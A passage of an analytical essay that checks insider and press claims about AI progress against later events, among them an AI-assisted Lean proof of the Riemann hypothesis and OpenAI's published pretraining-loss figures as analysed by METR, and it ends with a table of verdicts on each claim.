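One of the papers concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao called it the subject's biggest advance in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, called OpenAI's release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", and his praise deserves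 more weight than OpenAI's own because he works for a rival.

On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an unreleased research version of Claude had already tried and failed to prove the full hypothesis, which states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had previously proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. Claude raised that figure to 67.2%, with a formal proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

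On 20 November, 102 days after Scientific American's "no closer" assessment in August, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with a research version of Claude. In his statement, quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he wrote only "I believe I have". *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted on the first day that no outside expert had reviewed the proof. Scientific American may still have been right about the mathematics, since nothing in Alpöge's published account shows that the proof developed from the earlier result, but its assessment was a poor guide to how soon a proof would come.

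Alpöge had written the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every deduction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), reviewers also had to confirm that it proved the right statement, so they used separately written tools to compare its conclusion with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They rebuilt the proof independently, ran it through several checking programs, and confirmed that it used only Lean's standard axioms. The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof the next day.

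The same day, a Stanford mathematician posted someone else's draft proof, developed without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems with the proof. Outsiders could judge both claims quickly, and they reached different conclusions about them.

Alpöge's proof is correct, but hardly anyone understands it yet. The AI wrote a version in ordinary language that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it unreadable "slop". The Clay Mathematics Institute pays its $1 million prize for a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

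### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published a different kind of inside information. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to measure the loss. Give the model "I really like", look up the probability *p* it assigned to the word that really came next, such as "chocolate", and take −ln *p*. Then average over all *N* tokens in a text the model has not seen:

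loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each one 0.8 would have a loss of 0.22. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is a logarithm, the slower rate raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% a year, and the faster one raises it by about 17%. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow, since each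 further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, which has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, the best public model. On this one measure, published data support the claim, made by sources to Axios in November, that internal models were ahead of public ones.

METR's arithmetic is easy to repeat, but it relies on measurements that only OpenAI can repeat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Zvi, the blog's author, doubts this. The multiple of seven is uncertain too. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet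 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

There is also disagreement about what caused the steep section. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the steep section shows a company catching up, and the pace may not last. gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

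Anthropic's data support a weaker claim of acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. According to METR, as reported in Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had not flattened beforehand. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

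A model's loss is an imperfect guide to its ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The main capability indexes also show no break in early 2026 to match the break in the loss. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use long answers, and using them better would raise a model's test scores without changing its loss.

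The record also helps to settle the argument over Orion. Except in the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The employees of November 2024 had therefore noticed a real stall in OpenAI's pretraining. The improvement since early 2026 shows that the stall was temporary, and Raschka reads the same record as evidence that pretraining never reached a plateau. gw's account would explain how both the employees and Raschka can be right, because OpenAI could have stalled without pretraining having reached its limit.

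Pachocki also forecast that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods, like the one in mathematics, as early as 2027. This forecast cannot be checked yet.

### Checkable and vague claims

In this small set, claims that outsiders could check held up better than vague ones, though Weil's post was checkable and was the most clearly wrong. Outsiders also see a filtered selection, because a company can test a proof before publishing it and quietly drop one that fails.

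A more dependable advantage of checkable claims was that people found the mistakes in them sooner. The Erdős claim and the three faulty manuscripts each lasted about a day. The reports about Orion couldn't be compared with a product for 110 days, and OpenAI took two years to publish the data behind them. People can still argue about whether the super-agents arrived, and they will have the same trouble with Axios' November 2026 report and much of what Altman previewed that July.

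The Strawberry report shows that a claim nobody can check may still be good. Its source had direct knowledge, and the report named a project and the kind of problem it was meant to solve, so readers could at least recognise the result when it appeared.

### Overstatement and understatement

Insiders overstated AI capabilities twice, in claims about super-agents and about the Erdős problems. The clearest understatement came from outsiders, who took one disappointing model as a sign that rapid progress had ended. In 2026, expectations for AI in mathematics also proved too low. Tao had guessed 2050 at most a few weeks before Alpöge published, and in August Anthropic itself had called the Riemann hypothesis an "unreasonable challenge" for Claude.

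In these cases, insiders overstated capabilities more often than they understated them, but the same pattern would appear even if both errors were equally common. An exaggerated claim attracts people who want to refute it, and its author may have to retract it publicly. When an employee privately underrates a model, nobody demands a correction and usually nobody remembers. Staff who know of a strong result may also say nothing until the launch, which leaves outsiders expecting too little without any statement to count as an error.

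The insiders whose claims held up best reported only what they had seen. Orion's testers compared one model with its predecessors, and Wei reported a score on six problems. Weil, by contrast, described a successful literature search as ten new theorems, and Axios' sources described a browser agent and a research tool as a replacement for human workers.

| Date | Claim and who made it | Could outsiders check it then? | What followed | Time taken | Verdict |
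|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2024 | One source: OpenAI had shown officials Strawberry, a breakthrough useful for mathematics | No | o1-preview; the meetings remain unconfirmed | 16 days | Borne out on the technology |
| 9 November 2024 | OpenAI employees: Orion is a smaller advance than GPT-4 was. Many readers: AI is slowing down | No | A modest GPT-4.5, but faster progress through reasoning models | 110 days | Partly: right about Orion, wrong about AI |
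| 19 January 2025 | Unnamed insiders: "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks | No | Operator and deep research, both far more limited | 4 and 14 days | Partly |
| 20 January 2025 | Altman: no artificial general intelligence next month | Yes, by waiting | OpenAI released none | About 6 weeks | Borne out |
| 19 July 2025 | OpenAI: gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad | Yes | The proofs held up; Google's official score was the same | 2 days | Borne out |
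| 17 October 2025 | Weil: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Yes | The solutions were already in the literature | About 1 day | Not borne out |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems | Yes, about 45% of them by computer | OpenAI withdrew three | 1 day | Borne out so far, apart from those three |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude | Yes | Lean and Mathlib organisations endorsed it | 1 day | Borne out |
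| 22 November 2026 | OpenAI's data, as METR calculated: loss falling about seven times faster since February | The arithmetic, but not the measurements | Anthropic's loss also fell faster, less clearly | 12 days | Partly |
| 22 November 2026 | Pachocki: AI could bring a burst of advances in training as early as 2027 | Not yet | – | – | Undecidable |
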